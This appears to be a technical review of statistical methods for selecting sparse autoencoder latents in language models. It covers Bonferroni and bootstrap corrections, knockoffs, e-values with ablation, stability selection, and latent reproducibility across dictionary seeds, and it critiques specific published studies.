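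The main obstacle for SAEs is the size of $K$. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives an upper bound on $K$ that grows like $0.866\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ variables, which is about 111 standard errors for 16,384 latents. Considering only models with at most 20 latents reduces the upper bound to about 17.6, using a Bonferroni count of every possible coefficient. With 400 reviews per class, even a latent uncorrelated with the others on the list would need a $d$ of about 1.2 to exceed that bound. A researcher who wants to report coefficients for SAE latents would do better to split the data.

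### Counting false discoveries in survey answers

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, tests every latent in a dictionary while controlling the k-FWER. Carlson codes each latent as 1 if it fires on any token of a text and 0 otherwise, and prefers this to activation sizes because their meaning is not well understood. As with max-pooling, a latent is more likely to count as firing in a longer text.

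Each latent then gets one test. In a randomised experiment, the test compares the share of texts in each group on which the latent fires. Carlson sets a common threshold using a bootstrap, which simulates the scores to estimate how large they would get by chance. The method subtracts each latent's average, multiplies all the values in each text by one random normal number and recomputes the scores. Using the same number for every latent in a text preserves the correlations between latents. The threshold is the value that the $k$-th largest absolute score exceeds in 5% of the simulations.

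One application uses Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment on dissent. Participants learned that another person had joined a campaign to oppose defunding the police, then explained in their own words why they thought the person had joined. The experiment varied whether the person's tweet offered "social cover" by citing an article as the reason for joining. Carlson ran the 1,033 answers through a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 12,005 latents fired at least once.

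With $k=1$, two latents passed. Both detect references to articles and fired on about 13 percentage points more answers when the tweet offered cover. Their t-statistics, 5.02 and 4.80, would also have passed a plain Bonferroni correction, which requires about 4.6. With $k=5$, 11 latents passed, while the simple threshold of $0.05k/M$ would have admitted only three. Among the additional latents, Carlson highlights one for prestigious authors and institutions (up 7 points), one for incomplete reading of an article (up 12 points), and one for words such as "might" (down 13 points).

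The longer list is guaranteed to have at most a 5% probability of containing five or more false discoveries. Up to four of the 11 could therefore be false without violating the guarantee. It gives no assurance about any particular latent, including the three that Carlson highlights, apart from the two that also passed at $k=1$. Many of the others are probably not separate findings, since seven of the 11 descriptions contain the word "article".

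The guarantee is also only approximate. The bootstrap's error bound grows with $k^8\ln^5(pn)/n$ for $p$ latents and $n$ texts, and this ratio is about 440 million here. Such bounds are often far too pessimistic, so the threshold may well be accurate, but the theorem does not establish that for a study of this size. A simulation with shuffled group labels would be a useful check.

A second application shows why the null hypothesis matters. Carlson analysed 503 survey answers about the causes of inflation and reported 818 discoveries among 3,915 latents. The null hypothesis for each latent was that it never fires in the population. A single firing disproves that, and Carlson had already removed every latent that never fired. The test therefore identified only latents that fire fairly often.

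Carlson recommends registering the dictionary, the language model, the naming method and any filters before the analysis, although this was not done in either application. A researcher who wants to try several dictionaries can instead count all their latents in the correction, which raises the threshold only slightly. With three dictionaries of 16,384 latents instead of one, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 4.67 to 4.89 standard errors.

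### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar's sentiment study used model-X knockoffs to select 129 of 512 latents. The null hypothesis for each latent is that it adds no information about the label once the other latents are known. The method does not need p-values because it compares each latent with a synthetic copy, called a knockoff.

The copies must satisfy two conditions. Swapping any latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of latents and copies unchanged, and the copies must say nothing about the label beyond what the original latents do. Enkhbayar generated them as

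$$\tilde X = X(I-\Sigma^{-1}S) + UL^\top, \qquad LL^\top = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S,$$

where $X$ holds the centred activations, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, $U$ is random normal noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with the same number $s$ in every diagonal entry. The copies then have the same covariances with one another, and with the other latents, as the originals do. A copy's covariance with its own original is lower by $s$, which is what makes the two distinguishable.

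Enkhbayar then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to all 512 latents and their 512 copies, and computed

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of the latent's coefficient minus that of its copy. If a latent adds nothing, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many uninformative latents have $W_j \ge t$. The method selects every latent whose $W_j$ is at least $\tau$. This threshold is the smallest observed size $t$ of any $W_j$ for which

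$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t),$$

where $N_-(t)$ counts the latents with $W_j$ at or below $-t$, and $N_+(t)$ counts those with $W_j$ at or above $t$.

With a target of $q = 0.1$, the threshold was $\tau = 0.158$ and 129 latents passed. The formula requires $1+N_-(0.158) \le 0.1\times 129 = 12.9$, so at most 11 latents had a $W$ at or below −0.158. If the two conditions hold, this is good evidence that most of the 129 are informative.

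Under the method's assumptions, uninformative latents have negative values about half the time, and the method uses those negative values to estimate its error rate. Enkhbayar instead describes the most negative latents as encoding "actively misleading" patterns. The FDR is an average over repeated studies and does not limit the share of false discoveries in any one list, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false.

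The Gaussian formula is a larger concern because it produces exact knockoffs only if the latents are jointly normal. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero; the third-ranked latent in Enkhbayar's results fired on only 5.2% of the sentences. The knockoffs match the latents' means and covariances but not their zeros or their patterns of firing together.

This can produce false discoveries. Suppose one latent detects "not", another detects "good", and a third fires only when both fire. If the label depends on that combination, the third latent adds nothing once the other two are known. But a linear classifier can't represent the combination from the first two latents, so it gives the third a large coefficient. The third latent's Gaussian copy doesn't reproduce the combination and gets a smaller coefficient, so $W$ is positive even though the null hypothesis is true. Enkhbayar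 acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract, but in the introduction promises error control without assuming normality. Testing the method on labels simulated from known latents in the real activations could show how much the approximation matters.

The accuracy of 77.4% does not settle the question, because it was measured on the training sentences and pure noise could nearly match it. The main text attributes this accuracy to a classifier that uses all the latents and copies, but a figure caption attributes it to one that uses only the selected latents. Accuracy on new sentences, compared with that of 129 randomly chosen latents, would have been more informative.

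Enkhbayar also concludes that the unselected latents, about 75% of the 512, carry no signal. The method cannot support that conclusion, because two near-duplicate latents may both go unselected despite a strong association with sentiment, and other latents may have effects too small to detect. The paper's own figures suggest that some unselected latents do carry signal. The 383 unselected latents have an average $W$ of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.089, which puts the average about 2.4 standard errors above zero if the values are independent. If these latents were pure noise, removing the highest values should have pushed the average below zero.

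The 512 candidates were the most active of 32,768 latents. This filter did not use the labels, so it does not invalidate the test, but it excludes most rare latents. "The other latents" in the null hypothesis are therefore only the other 511 candidates.

The left-hand side of the formula is 1 even if no latent has a large negative $W$, so the method must select at least $1/q$ latents or none. The minimum is 10 latents at a 10% target and 20 at a 5% target. Knockoffs can therefore support a claim about a list of latents, but not about a single latent.

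### E-values and ablation

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses the effects of ablating a latent to test whether the latent is necessary to the model. The method replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

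*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains e-values as winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that ablating a latent lowers the right answer's score no more often than it raises it. A bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever ablation lowers the score and by 0.5 whenever ablation raises it. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor's wealth does not grow on average. If ablation lowers the score on 80% of prompts, the bettor's wealth typically passes 20 after about 16 prompts.

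The running total is called an e-process. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can check it as often as they like and stop at any time. With an ordinary p-value, someone who tests after every prompt and waits for a value below 0.05 will eventually get one, even if the null hypothesis is true. The e-process test is stricter, however. For a normal z-score, even the best possible stake reaches 20 only at a score of about 2.45, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test.

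To test many latents, Khera uses e-BH, Wang and Ramdas's version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. With $K$ candidates and a target FDR of $\alpha$, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $R$ for which the $R$-th e-value is at least $K/(R\alpha)$. The researcher then reports the first $R$ latents. As *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) describes, this controls the FDR under any dependence between the latents and at any stopping time.

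Khera applied the method to GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied. With a target false discovery rate of 5%, it found six latents among 89 candidates, and five of the six had published descriptions that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data. The e-BH rule implies that the sixth-largest e-value was at least $89/(6\times 0.05) \approx 297$. On a synthetic task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

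The comparison with knockoffs is less informative than it appears. If Khera used the same threshold formula as Enkhbayar with a 5% target, knockoffs had to select either none of the 89 latents or at least 20, so they could not have selected just six, however strong the evidence. The two methods also test different null hypotheses, so a latent could pass one test and fail the other without either being wrong.

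How Khera chose the 89 candidates matters more, but Khera does not explain the choice in the paper's abstract. If the choice used separate prompts, the guarantee applies to the 89 without adjustment. If Khera picked them because trial ablations on the same prompts looked promising, the e-values would be inflated. Choosing them by their activations on those prompts could also cause bias, because the same chance patterns might affect both the activations and the ablation effects.

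A simple way to allow for any selection is to set $K$ to the size of the whole dictionary and give every untested latent an e-value of zero. Replacing an e-value with zero can only lower its average, so the guarantee holds even if the researcher used the same prompts to choose which latents to test. For a dictionary of 24,576 latents, six discoveries would each need an e-value of at least 81,920 instead of 297. In the betting example, that takes about 61 prompts per latent instead of 31, and the researcher still ablates only 89 latents.

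Ordinary corrections also work for ablation effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated latents associated with a single token and measured the drop in that token's score. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the drop was significant in all eight combinations of model and dictionary, although it was 13 to 30 times larger in late layers than in early ones. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies anytime-valid methods to broader causal claims about a model's internal mechanisms. Bets that adapt to the variance of the data reduce the resources needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

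### Three null hypotheses

These methods correct for the number of candidates, but they do not all test the same thing.

| Null hypothesis | Methods | Two near-duplicates that both track sentiment | A latent that tracks a confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No association with the label | Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg, Carlson | Both can pass | Can pass |
| No added information, given the other latents | Knockoffs | Both may fail | Can pass if no other latent carries the same information |
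| No causal effect on the output | Khera | Both may fail, because ablating one leaves the other | Can pass if the model uses it |

The difference between the first and last rows can be large. Guo and colleagues selected latents in four models by applying Benjamini-Hochberg to a measure of each latent's importance for predicting the model's output. In one example, which they picked after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the highest-ranked of the 39 selected latents barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

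They also fitted a linear probe to each selected latent and used it to predict the effect of ablation. Among ablations that changed the output, the probes predicted the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

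To claim that a latent is associated with the label and also affects the output, a researcher has to reject two null hypotheses. The larger of the two p-values is a valid p-value for the combined claim, because the claim is false if either null hypothesis is true. The researcher can therefore apply Bonferroni or Benjamini-Yekutieli to these larger p-values across the dictionary, with no extra correction for running two tests per latent. Latents that the researcher never ablated get a p-value of 1.

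## Stability selection

Bonferroni and similar corrections need a p-value for every latent, but an L1-penalised classifier returns only a list of selected latents. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) control errors for selection methods like this by repeating the selection on many random halves of the data and keeping the variables selected most often.

### The algorithm and its bound

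The researcher draws half of the labelled texts at random, runs the whole selection rule on them and records the list. After $B$ half-samples, typically 100, the selection frequency of latent $i$ is

$$\hat\Pi_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}[i \in \hat S_b],$$

where $\hat S_b$ is the list from half-sample $b$. The method keeps every latent whose frequency is at least $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If the rule chooses $q$ of $p$ candidates per half-sample on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

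$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With 16,384 latents and 50 chosen per run, the bound is 0.19 at $\pi = 0.9$ and 0.76 at $\pi = 0.6$. Choosing 25 per run lowers it to 0.05 at $\pi = 0.9$, which keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the half-samples in pairs, by splitting the texts in two and running the rule on both halves. This makes the bound easy to derive. Let $u$ and $v$ be 1 if the rule selects a latent on the first and second half of a pair, and 0 otherwise. Since $(1-u)(1-v) \ge 0$, it follows that $u+v \le 1+uv$. Averaging over pairs shows that a latent can reach frequency $\pi$ only if both halves select it in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the pairs. The two halves have no texts in common, so if one half selects latent $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, both do with probability $\theta_i^2$. Markov's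 inequality then gives

$$P(\hat\Pi_i \ge \pi) \le \frac{\theta_i^2}{2\pi-1}.$$

If $\theta_i$ is at most $q/p$ for every unrelated latent, adding up these probabilities gives the bound.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann guarantee that condition by assuming that the rule does no worse than random guessing and that the unrelated variables are exchangeable, so the rule is equally likely to select any of them. Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions, but they instead bound the expected number of selected variables whose $\theta_i$ is below the average, $q/p$. Their bound holds even for a single pair, though they recommend 50. If the share of pairs in which both halves select a variable also has a single-peaked distribution, the bounds in the example fall to about 0.07 and 0.40.

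The change in what the bound covers matters for SAEs. Suppose 100 unrelated latents have much larger activations than the rest, and the researcher ranks latents by raw mean difference. Those 100 latents will fill all 50 places on every half-sample. About 25 of them will reach $\pi = 0.6$, and two or three will reach 0.9. Shah and Samworth's theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover these latents, because each has a selection probability of 0.5, far above the average of 0.003. Ranking by Cohen's $d$ avoids this particular problem.

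As in data splitting, texts that share a template or an author have to stay in the same half. Shah and Samworth also keep the class proportions equal in every half-sample. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which adds random noise to the variables, states that the researcher must also fix any tuning parameter in advance or compute it from the half-sample alone. *Back to the Future* (2026) ranks up to 228 candidate readability features by how often they are selected in 200 runs, each on 70% of the data. This is a reasonable way to rank features, but the bound does not apply because two 70% samples always overlap.

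### What a selection frequency measures

A latent with a selection frequency of 0.5 may be selected much less often in new datasets, because every half-sample comes from the same texts. A latent that scores well by luck on all the texts will tend to score well on each half too. If its z-score on the full data is $z$, its z-score on a random half varies around $z/\sqrt2$ with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A latent needs a z-score of about 2.96 to reach the top 50 of 16,384. The best unrelated latent has a z-score of 4.1 on the full data, so it reaches the top 50 in about 46% of half-samples, but it would do so in only 0.3% of new datasets of that size. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports a similar bias in simulations with L1-penalised regression.

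The same calculation turns each frequency threshold into a threshold on the full-data z-score. With 400 reviews per class and a rule that keeps the 50 highest scores, stability selection compares with Bonferroni as follows.

| Method | z-score needed on all the reviews | Unrelated latents expected to pass | Power at $d = 0.3$ | Power at $d = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4.67 | 0.05 | 34% | 84% |
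| Stability selection, $\pi = 0.6$ | 4.44 | 0.15 | 42% | 89% |
| Stability selection, $\pi = 0.9$ | 5.47 | 0.0007 | 11% | 57% |

At $\pi = 0.9$ the bound allows 0.19 false selections, about 250 times as many as actually occur, and stability selection misses most of the weaker latents. For a simple score, Bonferroni is the better choice because its guarantee is close to its actual error rate.

Stability selection is more useful for rules that choose variables jointly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They drew six genes from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production and shuffled the values of all the others. An L1-penalised regression tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, four of the six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one. When each gene's penalty also varied at random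 from run to run, all six did.

Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, try to recover some of the lost power. The original method uses only each variable's highest selection frequency across a range of L1 penalties. Melikechi and Miller instead average $(2\hat\Pi_i-1)^3$ over the penalties, counting frequencies below one half as zero. With many pairs, their bound shrinks in proportion to $q^6/p^5$ instead of $q^2/p$, which allows a much lower threshold. They applied their method to the colon cancer data that Ambroise and McLachlan had re-examined, aiming for at most half a false selection on average. The original method selected one gene, and theirs selected 16. A literature search linked all 16 to colon cancer, though the correct list is unknown.

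The tighter bound needs a stronger condition. An unrelated variable's chance of being selected on all six halves of three pairs must be at most $(q/p)^6$, as it would be if the pairs were independent. The pairs reuse the same texts, so they are not independent. In Melikechi and Miller's simulations, where 2% to 10% of the variables were relevant, false selections stayed fairly close to the target. A dictionary in which almost every latent is unrelated to the label is a harder case. With 50 latents selected per half-sample, 50 pairs and a target of 0.05 false selections, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.55, and about 0.25 unrelated latents would pass it on average.

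### Near-duplicates, splitting and absorption

Suppose a dictionary contains five latents that detect praise equally well. An L1 penalty tends to keep only one of a group of near-duplicates, and noise determines which one, so each latent has a selection frequency of about 0.2. All five miss the threshold, even though the classifier used one of them in every run.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that in a simple case, two near-copies of an important variable each have a selection frequency of about one half, while the frequency of a less important variable without a copy approaches 1. In their simulation with ten near-copies of an important variable and ten weaker variables, many of the weaker variables had higher frequencies than the copies. When latents are instead ranked by individual scores, near-duplicates have similar scores, so they enter the list together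 and leave fewer places for other latents.

Interchangeable units seem to be common in language models. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama 2 7B by how well they indicate a language skill, then trained probes on groups of neurons from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually from the top-ranked groups to the bottom, and even probes on the lowest-ranked neurons beat the random baseline.

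Dictionaries add the problem of feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to two or more narrower latents in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting with probes that predict a token's first letter from only $k$ latents. The score for the letter L rose sharply when the probe could use two latents instead of one, which suggests that the dictionary had split "starts with L" in two. The score for N barely changed. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries.

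Feature splitting can make a strong feature look unstable. Suppose a praise latent fires on 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. With 200 reviews per class in each half-sample, its score is about 7 standard errors from zero, and it makes the top 50 in every half-sample. A larger dictionary might split it into four latents, each firing on a different quarter of those reviews. Each of the four scores about 3.1 standard errors from zero and makes the top 50 in about 55% of half-samples on average, slightly below even the lenient threshold of 0.6.

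Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one latent detects praise and another detects the word "masterpiece". Training penalises every active latent, so it can add the praise direction to the "masterpiece" latent and leave the praise latent inactive whenever that word appears. The praise latent still fires on most positive reviews and can have a selection frequency of 1, but its name doesn't reflect this exception. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so a researcher who moves to a larger dictionary for more specific latents should expect more of these exceptions.

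### Selecting groups of latents

One remedy for near-duplicates is to count how often the rule selects at least one member of a group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention this, and Faletto and Bien develop it into a method with the same kind of error bound, where $q$ and $p$ count groups instead of variables. The five praise latents would have a group frequency of 1. The four pieces of the split latent would have a group frequency of about 0.96 if their scores vary independently.

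The researcher has to form the groups without using the labels. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a system that searches DNA and RNA sequences for predictive properties, puts features in the same group only if every pair has a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value. It then reports selection frequencies for individual features and for groups over 50 complementary pairs of subsamples.

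Grouping latents by correlation works for near-duplicates but not for the pieces of a split latent, which fire on different texts and so are not positively correlated. It also would not group the praise latent with the "masterpiece" latent that absorbed part of it. Grouping latents by how similar their directions are in activation space would probably work better in both cases. It may also help in comparing dictionaries, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents that rarely reappear after retraining still span reproducible subspaces.

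Large groups create a new source of false selections. If a rule picks 50 of 16,384 unrelated latents, a group of 500 independent ones will contain at least one of the 50 about 78% of the time. Faletto and Bien's bound does not rule this out, because it covers only groups with a low selection probability. Saveliev and colleagues run a check that would reveal the problem. They shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis, which should then select nothing. They also simulate labels from five known features and check that the method finds those five.

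A stable group supports a claim only about the group. If the researcher reports the most frequently selected member as "the praise latent", noise may have determined which member that was.

### Studies that resample the selection

Few interpretability studies resample their choice of SAE latents or neurons, and fewer still report selection frequencies. In the closest example for SAEs, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 open-ended questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical requests, such as recipes, and collected 100 answers to each. They ranked about 32,000 latents by how much more active they were on open-ended answers with philosophical vocabulary than on other answers, and repeated the ranking on 500 bootstrap samples of the answers.

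All 12 of the latents Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen highlight made the top 50 in every bootstrap sample. Exact ranks varied more. The first-ranked latent stayed in the top two in 95% of samples, while another ranged from 3rd to 22nd. They resampled answers, not questions, so practically every sample included answers to all 20 open-ended questions. The frequencies therefore show that more answers to the same questions would lead to the same latents, but not that different questions would. They ran the bootstrap on only one of their three models.

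Studies of neurons suggest that stability depends heavily on the amount of data. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons in the MLP layers of Qwen3-4B using subsets of a 378-problem programming set, then compared each selection with the one from the full set. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.89 with 200. Since the full set contains every subset, selections from two separate halves would probably overlap less.

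*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies protein language models, repeated its neuron selection with five random seeds and kept the neurons selected at least four times. Only 36% of the neurons selected at least once met this standard in one model, and 18% in another. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses bootstrap samples to filter language-specific neurons, replacing any neuron whose measured effect is positive in too few samples, for instance fewer than 90%.

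Changing the texts can change which latents are selected more than resampling the texts does. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected SAE latents after editing the same prompts in different ways. The average overlap between the resulting lists was about 0.35, so two lists of equal length shared about half their latents.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) resampled its test data 2,000 times to see whether removing the chosen neurons would still harm the target task before other tasks. Nine of ten positive results held in at least 90% of the resamples, and the tenth in only 39%. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) kept the neuron fixed and tested whether it received the same concept label on each resample. Neither design tests whether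 the researchers would have selected the same neurons again.

### Stable selection of a confound

A latent that detects a confound can have a selection frequency of 1, because every random half of the dataset contains the confound. Kantamneni and colleagues' punctuation latent, for example, had an AUC of 0.82. With 200 texts per class in each half-sample, it would score roughly 13 standard errors from zero, so a top-50 rule would select it practically every time. Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge that none of their reliability checks can generally distinguish a real cause from a proxy or a confound. They consider stability within one dataset weaker evidence than replication in independent datasets.

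Changing the selection rule may not remove confounds either. When Ma and colleagues ranked latents by how much more often they fired on reasoning text, instead of by AUC, the results barely changed. Of the top 100 latents, 96 responded to particular tokens and the other four were confounds.

Resampling can expose a confound if the researcher resamples the right unit. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study of GPT-2's failures, the strongest latent detected "the keys", one of only eight objects in the sentences. Random halves of the sentences would each contain about 22 of the 45 "keys" sentences, so the latent would be selected every time. If the researcher instead split the sentences by object, with four objects in each half, only one half would contain "the keys". The latent is almost inactive on the other objects, so its selection frequency would be at most about 0.5, too low for any threshold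 the bound allows. This works only if the confound varies between groups that the researcher has recorded.

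## Repeating the selection with other dictionaries and random ones

Stability selection resamples the labelled texts but always selects from the same dictionary. That dictionary also depends on its own training data and on the random seed that set its initial weights. With another seed, the praise latent might be missing, split in two, or pointing in a somewhat different direction. Resampling film reviews cannot show whether this would happen, so the researcher has to retrain the dictionary.

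### Matching latents between dictionaries

The latents of two dictionaries have no common order, so researchers match them by direction. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the first dictionary, $e_j$ is that of latent $j$ in the second, and all directions have length one, the similarity of the best match is

$$m_i = \max_j\, d_i^\top e_j.$$

Most studies count a latent as matched if its cosine similarity to a latent in another dictionary reaches 0.7. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Even so, unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never get that close.

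To check a selected latent, the researcher can proceed as follows.

1. Train at least two more dictionaries with the same settings but new seeds, and preferably with the training text in a new order.
2. Rerun the whole selection rule on the same labelled texts in each dictionary.
3. Find the best match of each selected latent in the other dictionaries, and see whether the rule selected the match too.
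4. Compare the subspaces that the selected lists span.

For the last step, let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two lists of $k$ latents. The overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/n$ for random ones in $n$ dimensions. For 20 latents in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, the random value is below 0.01. Real latents tend to crowd into some parts of the space, so the overlap between 20 arbitrary latents from each dictionary is a fairer baseline.

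If the rule keeps selecting matching latents across dictionaries, the researcher can report the latent. If the latents differ but the subspaces agree, the claim should be about the subspace. If neither the latents nor the subspaces agree, the finding is specific to one dictionary.

### How many latents come back

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B with two seeds and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. Lim and colleagues trained three dictionaries at each of several sparsity levels on Pythia-70m, a small research model. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent recurred. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026),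 in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens.

| Study | Dictionaries | What counts as recurring | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, two seeds | Match on both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 active latents per token | Match in another dictionary, on average | 75% |
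| Gerasimov and colleagues | The same | Match in at least 95% of the others | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 64 active latents | Match in both other dictionaries | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 256 active latents | Match in both other dictionaries | 3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | Match on both encoder and decoder | 29% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a match. The 75% and the 52% describe the same GPT-2 dictionaries. About 10% of those latents almost never recur, 52% almost always do, and the other 38% recur roughly 60% of the time. About two thirds would therefore match in both of two other dictionaries, close to the 64% for Pythia-70m. The two figures near 30% come from a stricter rule, which pairs latents one to one, separately by encoder and by decoder, and requires both pairings to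 agree.

Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. If so, the reported figure doesn't measure agreement between dictionaries trained with fresh seeds, which would probably be even lower.

Both Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues fed every run the same activations in the same order, so their figures measure only the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues think this probably made the latents easier to match.

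Two latents with similar decoder directions may still fire on different text, so Lim and colleagues compared activations for the stable latents in their two sparser settings. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. At least in these dictionaries, decoder similarity predicted similar activations well.

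### Sparsity, training data and neighbours

Dictionaries that use more latents per token are less reproducible. The GPT-2 dictionaries were TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. Raising that number from 32 to 80 increased the share of latents that almost never recur from 5% to 12%. In Pythia-70m, the share of stable latents fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256 active, 69% of the latents never fired, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70m's activations have just 512 entries, so 256 directions can probably reconstruct one in many ways, and the latents a dictionary learns then depend on the seed.

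The type of SAE matters too. On GPT-2, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an older type that uses an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, and 81% of its latents recurred in nearly every run. But it reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity. Depth also had a large effect in GPT-2, where 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

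More training data makes latents more stable, but only up to a point. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even with training up to 10 billion tokens. A dictionary trained on a few million tokens is therefore a poor basis for claims about single latents, but even a very long run leaves some latents unstable.

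Standard benchmarks do not show any of this. After 5 million tokens of training, the best single latent for a concept predicted that concept about as well as the best one in the 500-million-token dictionary, although hardly any latents matched between the two dictionaries. So a researcher could report nearly the same accuracy from both while describing different latents.

Few researchers can retrain a large public dictionary, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single training run. The best sign was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in placing directions. Crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.82,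 compared with 0.61 for firing frequency, and six such statistics together reached 0.87.

Crowding could have predicted matches just because a dense region offers more directions to match. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its geometry but destroys any correspondence, and the AUC fell to 0.50. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m also worked on GPT-2 (AUC 0.77), but only after they rescaled the statistics for the new model. Without rescaling, it scored 0.41, worse than guessing. These scores are good enough to decide which latents to check first, but not to justify trusting an individual latent in a dictionary that nobody has retrained.

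### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

Gerasimov and colleagues report that unstable latents in GPT-2 fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and that removing them harms the reconstruction much less. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mention a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, and use "phrase" 4% of the time, compared with 32%. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. A selected latent described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" is therefore a weak candidate for a reproducible feature, even if its score is excellent.

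Although individual unstable latents change from seed to seed, together they span nearly the same directions, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of another dictionary almost as well as for those of the first.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial activations with 32 entries, built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. The dictionaries still agreed on the plane itself far more than expected by chance.

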